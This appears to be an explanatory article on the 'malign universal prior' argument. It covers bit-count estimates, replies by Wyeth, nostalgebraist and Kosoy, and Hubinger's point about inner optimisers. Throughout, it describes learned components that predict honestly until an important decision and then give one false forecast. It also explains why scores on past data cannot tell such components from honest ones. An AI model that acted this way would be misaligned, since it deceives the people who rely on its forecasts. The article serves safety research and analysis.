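1. The prior penalises long programs but not slow ones, so it gives a lot of weight to programs that simulate an entire universe with simple laws.
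2. Intelligent life may evolve in some of these universes, and eventually control much of what happens there.
3. These beings could work out that their universe is simple, and that a program might use some easily described part of it as a forecast for another world.
4. If people in that other world use the universal prior for important decisions, the beings could gain influence there. They would arrange for that part of their universe to match the other world's data, then change it when an important decision depended on the forecast.

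Xu compares this to an imaginary programming language that requires typing every letter of a command ten times. The shortest way to write almost any program in it is to use one command that passes ordinary code to an ordinary interpreter. Any safety features of the new language then have no effect on that code. Similarly, the shortest program that predicts well might rely on the thinking of simulated beings with aims of their own.

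The alternative is a program that simulates our universe and picks out the data we are recording. Specifying exactly where those data appear may take many bits. The beings could save some of those bits by considering only places where someone uses this version of the universal prior to make an important decision, but their program also has to describe their own universe. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth more or less reduces the dispute to whether the bits saved outnumber the bits needed to describe the beings' universe.

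Xu's rough guesses show how uncertain this is. One candidate universe is the Game of Life, a cellular automaton. Xu estimates that its rules, a starting pattern and a way to read out one cell take about 128 bits (16 bytes). Knowing the version of the prior might save 20 to 30 bits, and considering only important decisions might save another 10. The beings would then need to save about 90 to 100 more bits by ignoring all the places that contain no predictor. This amounts to picking one place out of at least 10^27, which is conceivable in a universe as large as ours. But Xu also allows that a suitable universe might take 8,000 bits (1,000 bytes), and a saving that large seems very unlikely.

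### Would the error guarantee prevent this?

These programs can do damage even within the limit on total error. Suppose that just before an important decision, they have 1,000 times the weight of the honest program and all assign probability zero to the true next symbol. The mixture then gives that symbol a probability of about 1/1,000 and loses ten bits. If the honest program is 1,000 bits long, the guarantee allows about 100 such failures and doesn't restrict when they happen. A single failure at an important decision might do the damage.

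In the discussion of Wyeth's post, one participant suggested limiting the length and running time of programs, which keeps a similar guarantee. Another objected that a program with its own goals could predict correctly for as long as necessary and then make one false prediction at a useful moment.

The guarantee may also fail completely if people act on the predictor's forecasts, because the data then depend partly on those forecasts. If the predictor is uncomputable, so is the source of the data. A time-bounded mixture has a similar problem, since simulating a world that contains the predictor would take more than t steps.

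### The main replies

One objection is that the beings can't see how a program reads out their universe. They would have to guess which cell, field or pattern matters, and whether it stands for a 0 or a 1. Christiano answers that they could send the same message through many simple channels at once. Only a small share of the possible programs would have to use one of those channels, because the honest program also has to specify a particular readout.

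Another objection is that a program that predicts well and then misbehaves should be longer than one that simply predicts well. Xu replies that the beings would come up with the plan to misbehave on their own, so the program doesn't have to contain an instruction for it. People in our universe likewise make plans that the laws of physics do not spell out.

nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, pointed out that the beings live inside a computable program, so they can neither calculate the universal prior nor simulate anyone who uses it exactly. A reply to nostalgebraist's post argued that understanding a method well enough to influence it often takes much less computing than carrying it out. People can predict some of what a chess program will do, for example, without repeating its search. This reply is plausible for a bounded version of the prior.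 It is harder to assess for the exact version, since no one in a computable universe could ever use that.

Wyeth originally rejected Christiano's argument, reasoning that if the universal prior gives a simulation substantial weight, perhaps we should too. He partly changed his mind because Solomonoff induction doesn't take into account that a predictor has to be part of the world it predicts. It gives no special weight to the places where predictors exist, so the honest program needs extra bits to specify one of those places. The beings' program can do without some of those bits.

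But Wyeth thinks the prior is probably not malign in practice. For it to be malign, the beings' universe has to be simple, produce life fairly quickly and have plenty of computing power to spare. The beings also have to care about other worlds, and perhaps coordinate with rivals who want something else. Their programs also lose weight every time an important moment passes without interference.

### Would fast or small programs be safer?

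A limit on running time would exclude most programs that simulate a whole universe until life evolves, and the Speed Prior would give such programs very little weight because they take so long to run. However, a program could contain a reasoner without simulating the reasoner's evolution. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* argues that abstract reasoning can be both compact and efficient, so a penalty on running time might not remove the problem.

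The smallest circuit for a task might contain a reasoner with its own aims, even though it has little computation to spare. In 2019 Evan Hubinger argued that even a program chosen for its speed may run other programs that are slower than they need to be. For example, suppose the quickest way to solve a problem is to search for a suitable network and then run it. A search of 1,000 steps might find a network that takes 500 steps to run, for a total of 1,500. Finding a network that takes only 100 steps might require a search of 10,000. The faster method overall therefore runs the slower network, which could use 400 of its steps for something other than the task. This shows how an efficient program could contain a reasoner with other aims, but not that the smallest circuit for any real task does.

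David Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that the worry doesn't depend much on Solomonoff induction. Vanessa Kosoy similarly argues, in a review of Xu's post, that the worry could apply to any powerful learner that prefers simple explanations, treats its own observations as the thing to explain, and can reason well about what other universes might contain. Neural networks might eventually meet these conditions.

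Stronger search over programs makes the problem more serious. A weak optimiser may never find a program that contains a capable reasoner, but a perfect optimiser would find one if it had the best score. The tape-counting method would include every such program that runs within the time limit. If such a program had made the same predictions as an honest one, no score based on past data could be used to distinguish them. Choosing the single best program could therefore give a dishonest program control of every forecast, and averaging would help only if the honest programs had a reasonable share of the weight.

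Xu suggests choosing the reference machine at random, for example by basing it on precise details of history that would take a great deal of computation to simulate. The beings would then not know which version of the prior to target, and would lose much of their advantage. This would work only if they could neither simulate the history easily nor cooperate to cover many versions at once.
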